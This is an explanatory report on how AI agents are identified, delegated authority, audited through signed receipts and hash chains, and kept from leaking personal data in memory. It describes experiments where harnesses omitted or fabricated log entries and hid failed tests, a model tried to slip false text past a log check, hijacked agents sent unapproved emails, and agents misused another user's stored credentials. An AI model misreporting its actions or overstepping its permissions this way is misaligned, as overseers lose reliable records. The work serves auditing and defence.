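Anyone can type a display name, but a *verifiable identifier* comes with a way to check who is using it, normally a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign requests. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the private key. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by a trusted issuer, that a particular public key belongs to a particular identifier.

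Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to apply this to agents. Their paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. They treat an agent as a *workload*, meaning a piece of running software, and mostly reuse standards that already exist for workloads. For the correspondence copy, the process would be:

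1. The firm's identity service assigns the agent an identifier, made up of a name for the firm's systems and a path such as "warehouse/correspondence".
2. When the agent starts, the service checks evidence about its software and the machine it runs on. It then issues a *credential* that links the identifier to the agent's public key and has an expiry time.
3. The agent signs its request to the email system, which checks the signature, the credential and the agent's permissions.
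4. Before the credential expires, the service repeats its checks and issues a new one.

Short lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. A one-hour credential copied with its key at a random moment works for another 30 minutes on average, and a one-year credential for another six months. A thief who still controls the agent's machine may be able to obtain new credentials, so a short lifetime helps most when the thief has only the copy.

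Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, and only 21.9% treat agents as having independent identities. If the firm's agents all used one key, the email system couldn't tell them apart, and the firm couldn't cut off the sub-agent without cutting off the rest. Kasselman and colleagues advise against static API keys altogether.

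Waiting for a credential to expire is a slow way to stop an agent. A sub-agent that sends 20 emails an hour could send up to 20 more before a one-hour credential expired. The draft therefore also describes warning signals that services can send each other and requires a service that receives one to enforce the withdrawal of permission without undue delay.

The draft also requires that the model have no access to the agent's credentials, as in Anthropic's Managed Agents. But hostile text can still cause the model to request a harmful email, and the software will sign that request as usual. A valid signature on the email to the bank would show which agent sent it, but not that the agent was following the lawyer's instructions.

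### Unfinished standards

No official standard settles these questions yet. The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted Kasselman and colleagues' draft, and by 9 September 2026 it had replaced the July version with its own version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Like all Internet-Drafts, it is a working document that can change at any time.

Minutes of a July IETF meeting record broad support for the draft but disagreement about its terms. One participant opposed adopting it at that stage because it conflated definitions, and another asked whether the group could separate agents from workloads. This disagreement affects the warehouse example because the July version requires each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay stable for the lifetime of that identity, but doesn't specify whether two copies of an agent count as one agent or two.

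The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), invites comments on a possible demonstration project. Its questions include whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

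NIST published the paper as a draft on 5 February. NIST accepted comments until 2 April, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* (2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), which announces a conference talk on NIST's next steps, reports over 600 formal responses. The talk is scheduled for 10 November, so for now, organisations that deploy agents have to choose their own rules for naming them.

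### Delegating a user's authority

An identifier shows the bank which agent is writing to it, but the bank may also want to know whose authority the agent has. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth, the system that lets a person give one website limited access to an account on another without sharing a password.

To let the correspondence copy use her email account, the supervising lawyer logs in to an *authorization server*, which shows her what access the agent has requested. If she approves, the server sends the agent a one-time code. The agent proves its identity with its credential and exchanges the code for an *access token*, which names both the agent and the lawyer. The email system can then apply rules about each of them, and its records can show that the agent acted for her.

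The lawyer's approval has to go through the authorization server. Her click on a confirmation button in the agent's own window doesn't count as authorization by itself, so a hijacked agent can't create a valid approval by claiming that she clicked. For sensitive actions, the server can send a request to her phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with the number of decisions agents make, and Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that mid-task approvals may need further design work.

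When the correspondence copy creates a sub-agent, it passes on some of its authority. The basic rule is that each step may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. If *A*₀ is the set of actions the lawyer may take, *A*₁ the set she delegates to the correspondence copy and *A*₂ the set that the copy delegates to the sub-agent, then:

*A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". The lawyer may send any document in the matter folder to anyone involved in the purchase. She might let the correspondence copy send the survey to the bank and routine letters to the surveyor, and the copy might let the sub-agent send only the letters. The email system would then have blocked the lease on day 27, whatever the sub-agent had in its context.

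Narrowing each agent's set of permissions doesn't limit what the agents can do in total. If the correspondence copy may send the bank one email and passes this permission to two sub-agents, neither has more authority than its parent, but the bank could receive two emails. The email system would have to count messages across the whole chain to prevent this.

Long chains are also hard to check. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but no deployed standard verifies a chain of several. A proposal submitted to the IETF lists what a receiving organisation needs to establish: which agent is acting, what authority it has, who delegated that authority and through how many intermediaries, and which person it ultimately serves. Ideally, the bank could establish all of this without contacting the law firm when the email arrives.

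Many systems avoid the problem by letting a sub-agent use its parent's credentials. Karthik Rampalli told the July meeting of the IETF group that every request then appears to come from the parent, and he presented a proposal called PEDIGREE to address this. An investigator would trace the lease to the correspondence copy and might waste time looking for a mistake in the wrong instance. Other participants questioned how agents could share credentials that require proof of a private key, and suggested that existing OAuth features could prevent the sharing.

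### The case for agent IDs

Chan and colleagues propose a standard way to attach information to agents that deal with outsiders. Their *agent ID* identifies an instance and links to facts about it, such as certificates showing which tools it can use and how much autonomy it has. They call the link between an agent and a legally responsible person or company *identity binding*, and compare it to car registration, where a registry links a number plate to a driver.

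Their argument is partly about responding to incidents. An earlier paper, *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), warns that an agent can take several consequential actions before anybody notices. Afterwards, regulators need a way to identify the user and hold them accountable. An ID that accompanies everything an agent does, including its use of tools, would help more than a watermark on its text. If the bank could read the sub-agent's ID, it could tell the firm which instance to stop.

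Instance IDs also allow a narrower response when one agent sends the wrong document. Thousands of customers may use the same model, and blocking them all would be excessive. A bank could instead refuse messages from that instance, or accept payment requests only from agents with a particular certificate. The 2025 paper also argues that people will be more willing to deal with agents if they can hold somebody responsible when things go wrong.

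Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits of agent IDs. An ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so the first organisations to adopt one gain little. People can strip identifying metadata from a message and may be able to remove a watermark. Many online accounts lead to a pseudonym rather than a legal person.

Stopping an agent may also require stopping every sub-agent it has created, but Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no method for determining when an agent had created one. The law firm can label sub-agents that its own harness starts, but its register would have no entry for a sub-agent that an agent started through an outside service.

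IDs also create new risks. Someone who steals the sub-agent's private key could send messages that appear to come from the law firm, and the firm might have trouble proving that it didn't send them. An ID can also help people target a user. A seller who recognises a wealthy buyer's agent can quote a higher price or prepare a document to manipulate that agent.

### How identifiers link a user's activities

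Suppose that before choosing this warehouse, the client had an agent ask about six others. If the agent used the same identifier each time, the six sellers could compare their records and see that the same buyer had approached them all. They might learn how much the buyer had offered elsewhere without learning the buyer's name. If one of them later found out the name, that seller could link the whole history to the buyer.

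A *pairwise identifier* prevents this simple comparison. The agent uses a different label with each seller but keeps the same label whenever it returns to that seller, so each seller can recognise a returning customer and report a problem. A label that lasted for only one conversation would reveal even less, but a seller who had blocked an abusive agent couldn't recognise it when it returned.

Recipients can still link an agent's messages by their contents. If the agent asks every seller for 4,200 square metres, a loading bay for six lorries and completion by 28 August, the sellers can match the requests without any identifier. Access tokens can also reveal more than the recipient needs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend limiting the personal information in them, restricting each token to its intended recipient, and logging token numbers or hashes instead of whole tokens.

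Accountability and privacy also depend on how often the agent has to identify itself. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes options ranging from never to once per session, once per request or once per message. More frequent identification makes it easier to prove who did what, but also leaves a more detailed trail for somebody to collect.

### China's split-knowledge system

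He and colleagues describe a national system in China that links agents to real people while hiding those people's names from the services the agents use. Several of them work for organisations that run the system. They planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026, and they report no results from the system's use.

The system divides the link between an agent and its user into two parts, an approach called *split-knowledge binding*. The user first verifies their identity, including through a facial check, with a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry then sends a reference number, without the user's name, to the State Information Center (SIC), a public institution under China's economic planning agency. The number is a pairwise identifier, so any other organisation would receive a different one for the same person.

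The user then registers the agent's public key with SIC. SIC records that the key belongs to the person with that reference number and issues a credential confirming that the agent has a verified user. When the agent contacts a service that requires accountability, it presents a fresh proof based on this credential, and the service keeps a copy. To trace the agent, a legal authority must order SIC to hand over the reference number and then order the ministry to match it to a name.

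| Party | What it holds | Can it name the agent's user? |
|---|---|---|
| A service that the agent contacts | The agent's identifier and a record of its requests | No, unless the agent's activities reveal the user |
| Several services together | A combined history of the agent | No, with the same exception |
| China's internet registry | The agent's address | No |
| SIC | The reference number and all the agents linked to it | Not alone |
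| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the person's name | Not alone, because it has no record of the agent |
| A legal authority that compels both agencies | Both parts of the link | Yes |
| A person the agent has harmed | The agent's identifier, if they have it | Only through a legal process |

This table covers individual users. When the user is a company, a different registry verifies it, and He and colleagues consider privacy less of a concern because company registrations are largely public.

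The design protects users from businesses. Neither a shop nor a hacker who steals the shop's records can look up a user's name, and a leak from one agency exposes only half of the link. But the agent's public identifier is the same everywhere, so services can still combine their records of a particular agent. SIC can also group all the agents that belong to one person.

The protection from the state is much weaker. Both agencies belong to the same government, and no technical barrier stops an authority from compelling both, even for many people at once. He and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the two-step process at least leaves a record at each agency, which makes misuse more visible. That advantage is small at present, because no oversight body can combine the two sets of records and the system doesn't notify the person whose name has been revealed. SIC can also block all of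 a person's agents at the request of authorised agencies, and the rules for appealing such a decision are unsettled.

Tracing may also lead to the wrong person. The system verifies each user only once, so somebody could pay a stranger to pass the facial check and then register any number of agents in the stranger's name. Sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system also share its private key, so a trace can't show which of them acted. In the warehouse example, the trace would lead to the correspondence copy and its sub-agents as a group.

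He and colleagues compare two alternatives to their own system. In the European Union's digital wallet, users hold their own credentials and choose what to reveal. This protects them better from the state, but a user who chooses to reveal nothing can't be held accountable. The second alternative uses cryptography to divide the power to unmask a user among *n* parties, so that unmasking requires any *k* of them to cooperate. If *k* is 3 and *n* is 5, two corrupt parties can't unmask anyone, and a legitimate trace can still go ahead when two parties are unavailable. He and colleagues concede that this resists abuse better than their system, though the government would probably appoint the parties, and managing their keys across a whole country would be difficult.

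The best design depends on whom the user has most reason to fear. Split-knowledge binding suits someone who mainly wants to hide from businesses and lives where courts effectively restrain the authorities. He et al. advise against using it where that condition isn't met, and decline to judge whether China meets it.

A law firm could apply the same idea on a small scale. Its agent could use a different identifier with each outside party, while the firm keeps a private register that links each identifier to an instance, a parent, a model version and the lawyer who delegated authority. The six sellers would have no common label to compare, but the bank could still report the identifier on the email that contained the lease. The bank would depend on the firm to keep the register accurate and to answer honestly.

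## What can an audit receipt prove?

On day 30, the client asks what his bank received and who authorised it. The firm's register shows that a sub-agent emailed the lease on day 27, but the supervising lawyer remembers approving only the building survey. The firm keeps the register, and its agent's harness logs the agent's actions, so a client who suspects the firm of hiding a mistake will want evidence beyond the firm's own account.

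How much a signed receipt can prove depends mainly on who wrote it, and on whether anybody would notice if it were missing.

### The parts of a receipt

The email of day 11, which carried the survey, might have this receipt:

| Part | Value | What the firm could not show without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | warehouse-01, with its model version | Which agent sent the email |
| Principal | Supervising lawyer | For whom the agent was acting |
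| Action and arguments | Send email, to the bank's address, with attachment 7c1e | What the bank received |
| Grant | Approval number 204 on the authorization server | That anybody had approved the email |
| Time | Day 11, 10:42 | Whether the approval came first |
| Signature | Made with the email system's private key | Who vouches for the receipt, and whether it has changed |

The arguments are the details that determine an action's effect. Without them, "send email" could refer to sending either the survey or the lease. Here, 7c1e stands for the survey's hash, which would be much longer in practice. Anyone with a copy of the survey can recalculate the hash and compare it, but the hash reveals nothing about the survey's contents to someone without a copy.

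The signature covers all the other parts together, so nobody can copy a grant from one receipt into another without invalidating the signature. The software has to write the parts in a fixed format, because the same facts in a different order would give a different hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a standard encoding for this reason. It also keeps separate records of the action the model proposed and the command that ran, along with the result and hashes of the material the agent had consulted. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may prohibit customers from logging it.

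A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the receipt's values and that nobody has changed them since, but the values may still be false.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

Somebody who can't alter a signed receipt might still delete it. A *hash chain* makes this harder by calculating each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ is the hash stored beside the entry. In a toy version, the software represents each entry as a number. Starting from *h*₀ = 0, it calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits.

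| Entry | Number | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lawyer approves the survey for the bank | 12 | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 |
| 2. The agent emails the lease to the bank | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, so 29 |
| 3. The agent updates the summary | 30 | 7 × 29 + 30 = 233, so 33 |

Somebody who wants to hide the mistake changes "lease" to "survey" in entry 2, which changes the entry's number to 52. An auditor recalculates the entry's hash as 36, sees that the log recorded 29, and detects the edit. If the editor had also replaced 29 with 36, the auditor would still detect the edit, because the hash for entry 3 would come out as 82 instead of the recorded 33.

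An editor who can rewrite everything after the change can also replace 33 with 82, and every hash in the log will then be correct. Only someone who had kept a copy of the original final hash outside the log, called a *checkpoint*, would notice. Real hash functions work the same way, except that nobody can feasibly find a different entry with the same hash, whereas in the toy version an entry numbered 145 would also give 29.

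Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a chain by editing and deleting events at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the last event because there was no later entry to check it against. Storing a combined hash for each batch of 100 events made these changes detectable too. To detect two conflicting versions of the log, each internally consistent, they also had to publish the batch hashes outside the operator's control. These results follow from how hashes work, so the test mostly confirms that the software works as intended.

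The hashes were published on a public blockchain. Based on measured computing costs, the estimated price per 100,000 events is $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Someone who takes over the agent's machine can still rewrite events whose hashes haven't been published yet, which at one event a second means up to 100 seconds of history. Parties who already agree on a trusted timestamping service could use it instead of a blockchain.

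### An action that nobody recorded

Suppose the harness never wrote an entry for the lease, so the log contains only the approval and the updated summary. The first hash is still 12, and the second is 7 × 12 + 30 = 114, so 14. The auditor recalculates both, and both match. A checkpoint wouldn't reveal the omission, because the outsider who kept it would also have recorded 14.

The chain is valid because nobody changed the log after the harness wrote it. This property is called *integrity*. *Completeness* means that the log contains every event it should. The formula can't test for completeness because it refers only to entries that exist, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. A chain can't test accuracy either. If the harness had recorded a survey email that it never sent, the false entry would still have had a valid hash.

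A record can omit events even when no one is being dishonest. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such omissions in SWE-agent, a widely used programming harness that accepts one tool request at a time. When a model sent several requests in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and asked for a single request, but the record it saved included neither the reply nor the rejection. It dropped requests for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs with one model. The saved records contained nothing false, but a reader couldn't tell from them that anything was missing.

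### The 28 falsified runs

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which a harness kept a hash chain over its own log. The chain flagged none of 28 injected omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

In the experiment, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to aider, another programming agent, and made it write false records as it worked. In 14 of the 28 runs, the harness left the model's reply out of the record, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still passed verification in all 28 runs.

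That result was inevitable, because the harness calculated the chain from whatever it had just written. It illustrates the difference between integrity and accuracy, but it doesn't measure how often real logs are wrong. The outside log's perfect score is also weak evidence by itself, because the researchers knew in advance what was false.

The later tests are more informative. Every harness has to call a model and act on its environment by running programs or changing files. A separate process records these calls and actions in a log the harness can't write to, and software compares that log with the harness's own record. The harness omitted any reply that appears only in the log, and invented or changed any text that appears only in its own record.

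| Test of the outside log | Alterations found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider writes false records | 28 of 28 | Not measured |
| Altered records from runs with a second model | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Altered records from runs with a third model | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The single false alarm in the middle row makes the software look too accurate. A harness legitimately writes some text of its own, such as error messages, so the comparison needs a list of exceptions, and the researchers wrote part of that list after reading these records. With only the exceptions they had named beforehand, the software flagged 37 of the 115. The results of the last test are the most reliable because the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began.

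Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to insert false text that the comparison would miss. The comparison caught all newly written text, but it missed genuine sentences repeated from elsewhere in the record in all 35 attempts. They then changed the rules so that each item in the outside log could be used to verify only one item in the record, and the next 50 attempts failed.

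Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. One model that examined the harness's records flagged 49% of the altered ones and 5% of the originals as altered. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

Second logs seem to be rare. In the source code of 16 agent frameworks, Dai and colleagues found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Only three kept a log that the software could add to but not alter. A language model inspected the code and a second model agreed with it on 15 of the 16 frameworks, but the study's human reviewers did not check this finding. The experiments cover only programming tasks of at most seven minutes.

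### Turning a promise into a claim that records can settle

A firm might promise its clients that a person approves every external email. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a promise until the firm specifies the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would show whether it was followed, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao's worked case is a constructed teaching example, and no agent was run. In it, a firm's document agent summarises a matter folder and emails documents, much like the warehouse agent. The firm narrows its promise to the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of a policy called P-7. P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve each such email in advance, through a grant that specifies the recipient and the attachment's hash.

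The agent logs its own actions, the authorization server logs grants, and a *mail gateway*, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs deliveries. An auditor compares the three logs for each email.

| Email | Agent's log | Grant log | Gateway log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | The user approved this recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 | Delivered at 10:02:15, with a matching attachment | Complied |
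| tx-23 | Has a confirmation from the chat window but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to an outside address | Broke the policy |
| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the number that links the logs | Lost for that hour | Delivered | Undecidable |

A claim is *supported* if the records demonstrably cover every relevant action and each action complied. The evidence supports the claim that tx-19 complied, because three separately written logs agree. It doesn't yet support the claim about March, because the auditor hasn't matched every other delivery.

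A claim is *contradicted* if the records establish at least one violation. Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim about March, however many other emails complied. This verdict depends on the grant log being complete for the period in which somebody could have approved the email, because a missing part of the log might contain the grant.

This problem arises with tx-31 because the firm lost the grant log for that hour while moving its data to new storage. Without the log, the auditor can't tell whether the user approved the email. The auditor should therefore report the compliance of tx-31 as *undecidable* and name the missing record. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, although losing the log is itself a failure.

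The gateway also recorded a fourth email with an attachment. This email is missing from the agent's log, even though the log is signed and chained and passes every check. The agent may have sent the email without logging it, or a person may have used the same account, so this case is undecidable too.

One unapproved email in an agent's log is enough to contradict the claim that it sent only approved emails, but no number of approved ones can support the claim, because the agent may have left others out. For example, the agent might send only approved emails in March, or it might send the same emails plus an unapproved lease and leave the lease out of its log. An auditor who reads only that log sees identical records in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

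Zhao develops this into a proof that signatures, chains and checkpoints cannot support a claim when a violation could leave every independent record unchanged. Zhao assumes that the other systems record accurately and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. The fabrications in aider show that a harness can invent entries, so an auditor should also look for logged emails that the gateway never delivered. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

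On day 30, the law firm could use the same approach to check the claim that the bank received only documents the supervising lawyer had approved for it. The grant log contains one approval, for the survey, but the gateway shows that the bank received the survey on day 11 and the lease on day 27. If the grant log is complete, the records contradict the claim.

### Why a chat confirmation is not an authorisation

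In Zhao's case, the agent's log for tx-23 contains a confirmation under the user's name. The email still broke the policy, because P-7 requires a grant.

A hijacked agent could have invented the confirmation, and under the IETF draft on agent identity such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". Even a genuine click may not show what the user approved. The warehouse agent might ask "Shall I send the document to the bank?" and the lawyer might click "yes", thinking of the survey. If the agent then attaches the lease, the log will contain the same "yes" as if it had attached the survey.

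A grant under P-7 identifies the exact attachment by its hash, and the firm can configure its gateway to check the grant before delivery. If the agent swaps the survey for the lease, the hashes differ and the gateway blocks the email.

The finding about tx-23 is narrow. The records can't show whether the user wanted to send the email, and a grant doesn't show what the approver understood. Under P-7, one grant can list several documents for the same recipient, which spares approvers separate requests. The lawyer can review the batch once, and the gateway can still check each attachment.

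### Who should write the receipt?

A receipt is more convincing if its writer had no part in the action and no reason to misreport it, but such writers are harder to recruit.

| Writer | Trust | Cost | Adoption | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Lowest, because one error or attack can affect both the action and the receipt | Very low | Needs nobody else's cooperation | Stays with the operator |
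| Harness | Protects against a confused model, but not a faulty or dishonest harness | About 0.05 milliseconds and 512 bytes per event in Agent Flight Recorder | Ordinary logs are common, independently checkable ones rare | Stays with the operator unless disclosed |
| Gateway | Separate from the agent, but often run by the same organisation | Another system to maintain, which every action must pass through | Practical where a gateway already exists, as for email | The gateway handles the contents |
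| Receiving service | Separate from both the agent and its operator | About 0.45 milliseconds and 467 bytes in Sello, plus publication | None for Sello as of May 2026 | The service already has the contents, and encryption hides them from others |

Sello is a design for receipts written by the receiving service, which Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, calls "receiver-attested". It works as follows:

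1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token's issuer has signed it, so a hijacked agent can't substitute another key.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
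4. The owner finds the receipt by searching for the token's hash, then checks the signature and decrypts the contents.

The agent's operator can't forge a receipt without a service's signing key. Checking a receipt takes about 0.28 milliseconds, and an owner could check 100,000 in about 32 seconds. These measurements come from a laptop with a simulated log, so they exclude the delay of publishing over a network.

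The main obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera reports that no service had adopted Sello and suggests that regulators might require receipts, or that payment systems might pay only services that issue them. For the day 27 email, the bank's mail system would have had to write the receipt to solve the law firm's problem.

Sello also doesn't guarantee a complete record. An agent that acts through a service that doesn't issue receipts leaves no trace in the log. The log's operator could return ten receipts when there are twenty, and all ten would pass every check. Sello keeps receipts only partly confidential, because the public can see which service signed each one and which ones share a token. An observer could count an agent's dealings with a particular bank without reading any of the receipts.

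Figuera scores seven other systems against the four properties that define Sello and finds that none has all four, which is unsurprising because the criteria come from Sello's own design. The comparison also lists one of these systems, Signet, as lacking receiver signing, although Figuera describes Signet's receiving server as signing its responses with its own key.

How independent the writer needs to be depends on who doubts the record. If the supervising lawyer wants to check on the agent, a gateway run by the firm's IT staff is independent enough. A client who distrusts the firm has less reason to accept that gateway's log, because the firm controls it. The bank's copy of the email would be better evidence, even without a cryptographic receipt.

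The model's provider can also act as an outside witness. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their own log exactly. Comparing the two can reveal a change to the exchange with the model, but it can't show whether an email reached the bank. A firm that has asked its provider not to store its data has no copies to retrieve.

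### Receipts for checks

Receipts can also help an agent's next run. Suppose one run leaves a note on day 25: "Checked the account number in the completion statement against the contract." A run that prepares the payment on day 28 reads the note and skips the check. But the earlier run may have stopped before finishing, the numbers may not have matched, or somebody may have revised the statement since. A summary may also have turned "will check" into "checked", the kind of false certainty that Lin and colleagues warn about.

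The harness could accept the check as done only if it finds a receipt *r* that meets three conditions for the current document *d*:

valid(*r*) ∧ result(*r*) = pass ∧ hash(*r*) = *H*(*d*)

The receipt must have a valid signature from the program that made the comparison, record a pass, and contain a hash that matches the document's current hash. If the statement's hash was 5b20 on day 25 and is 9e47 on day 28, the harness makes the new run repeat the check. A receipt for a comparison of two documents needs a hash for each.

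The program that runs the check should supply the result, rather than the agent. Dai and colleagues showed why in 14 runs with a harness that changed failed tests into passes before the results reached the model or the log of its traffic. The log of programs still had the test's *exit code*, a number that a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. The exit code exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, and raised no false alarms in 14 control runs.

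A receipt still can't show that a check was a good one. If a fraudster had put the same account number in both the contract and the statement, the comparison would pass. When a check requires judgement, such as looking for restrictions in the lease, software can confirm only that the agent opened the file. The handoff note should then record that an earlier run read the lease and link to its findings, so that the next run doesn't assume they were verified.

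Receipts can also prevent an approval from being reused. If the gateway marks the lawyer's grant as used once the survey is sent on day 11, a later run that finds the approval in memory can't use it to send a second email.

### What laws and draft standards require

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to Zhao, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products in Annex I. Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, so a law firm's document agent may not be covered. Figuera notes that Article 26 also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to keep logs for six months, which can conflict with a request to erase personal data.

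Published accounts differ on whether these logs must be tamper-evident. *VAP Framework* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, lists tamper-evident storage among the Act's requirements, but Bindschaedler and colleagues state that Article 12 does not prescribe cryptographic protection. The article's wording supports their reading, because it requires only that the system can record events. The article also doesn't specify who must write the log, so a record the harness keeps about itself might satisfy it.

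The IETF working group's draft on agent identity, which developed from the one by Kasselman and colleagues, goes further. It requires tamper-evident audit records that let somebody reconstruct what an agent did and what authority it had. But as Zhao points out, the minimum fields include the action an agent requested and not its arguments. A record that met this minimum could show that the sub-agent emailed the bank, but not that it sent the lease. Guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, asks developers to log the arguments too.

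Individuals have submitted other proposals to the IETF, none of which is a standard. Cowper (2026) describes one whose mandatory fields include the agent's identifier and version, the session, the time, and the type and details of each action. That proposal was due to expire on 29 September 2026. *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a separate signed record of each authorisation. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) would build audit records on OAuth and the existing standards for identifying software.

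NIST's July 2026 draft on documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves complete systems to future work, so it defines no place to describe an approval step such as the one in P-7. A companion draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluations and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk calls for audit trails, but *AIVS* (2026), another IETF proposal, notes that the framework deliberately prescribes no format for them.

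For now, the law firm has to choose its own fields. To answer the client's question, the firm's gateway should record each email's recipient, the attachment's hash, the grant and the sending agent's identifier. The firm should regularly check that every entry in the gateway's record appears in the agent's log, and vice versa. Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed to reach a verdict, so the gateway doesn't have to store another copy of the lease.

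## Can personal data in agent memory be kept private and deleted?

The lease that the sub-agent sent to the bank names a guarantor, who promised to cover a former tenant's rent, and gives her home address. The warehouse agent has also read the lease, so its summary, search index and logs may contain the address too. If the guarantor asks the law firm to delete her details, the firm needs to find every copy.

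Until then, her address could leak in three ways. The agent could retrieve it while working for another client's lawyer. Somebody could extract it by asking the agent carefully chosen questions. Or the agent could put it somewhere it doesn't belong while working for the right lawyer, such as in a letter to the surveyor. An access check can keep the address from another client's lawyer but not out of the surveyor's letter, because the lawyer who asked for the letter is allowed to see the address.

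### When one user's data reaches another

Some memory systems keep every user's entries in one pool and search it by similarity, and two clients buying warehouses will have similar entries. In a study called MemLeak, which Lin and colleagues summarise, Mudgal and colleagues used synthetic users to show that a pooled search could return another user's entries. Any one of three fixes could block this:

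- Divide the store so that each search covers only one user's entries.
- Keep the pool, but filter the search by each entry's owner.
- Check the owner of whatever the search returns before the model receives it.

Dividing the store is the simplest fix, but it makes sharing harder. The other two depend on correct owner labels, which are easy to lose when a system derives one entry from another. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes such a bug in a memory system under development. A user called Alice saved a note about meeting Mallory, and a background process turned it into a shorter fact but left the owner blank. The system treated a blank owner as "shared with everybody", so another user who searched for Mallory would find Alice's meeting. The developers caught the bug before it exposed any outside user, and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the note to the fact.

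Copying one owner isn't enough for a summary that draws on several people's entries. If *d* is the summary and *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are its sources, a cautious rule is:

scope(*d*) = scope(*p*₁) ∩ … ∩ scope(*p*ₙ)

Here scope means the set of people who may see an entry, and ∩ means the people in both sets. If a summary combines a source open to the whole firm with one open only to the supervising lawyer, only she may see the summary.

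A memory store also needs to enforce its labels wherever data can leave it. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a commercial memory service that divides a customer's agents into groups called fleets. About 44% of searches from one fleet returned an entry belonging to another, and a seventh of searches from the fleet that owned the entry failed to find it. Agents could also fetch an entry directly, and for these requests the service initially checked only which customer the agent belonged to. After a repair in May 2026, the service handled all 72 direct requests correctly, refusing 36 and allowing 36.

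### Retrieval limited to the requesting principal

Verifiable Memory Governance, the set of requirements that Lin and colleagues propose, includes a condition called *principal-scoped retrieval*. For every query *q* and every principal π:

*R*(*q*, π, *M*ₜ) ⊆ {*m* ∈ *M*ₜ : π ∈ scope(*m*)}

*R* is the set of entries that the search returns from the memory *M*ₜ. The condition requires that the principal currently have permission to see every entry in *R*. Permissions change, so a lawyer who leaves the warehouse matter on day 20 should get nothing from it on day 21. The condition covers searches that return whole entries. If the system combines entries into an answer first, it also needs to check everything that contributed to the answer.

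Private data in memory is more dangerous when an agent can act on it. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained another user's login details. Without memory, an agent using a DeepSeek model never misused the other user's account and completed 30 of 35 tasks. When the memory presented the details as a plain record, the agent misused the account in 31 of 35 runs and completed only 11 tasks. Tagging the record reduced misuse to 23 runs, and adding a caution reduced it to one. With the same caution, Claude Sonnet still misused the account in 16 runs. The safest format for DeepSeek was a description of a past event tied to its owner, which led to no misuse and 24 completed tasks.

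In a simulated shop, the same study found no such effect. The five most relevant notes included another customer's record in 86 of 115 tasks, but the agent accessed another customer's data in only one task in each condition, with or without memory. The researchers don't take this as evidence that memory is safe there. Whether a leaked entry does harm seems to depend heavily on what the agent can do with it.

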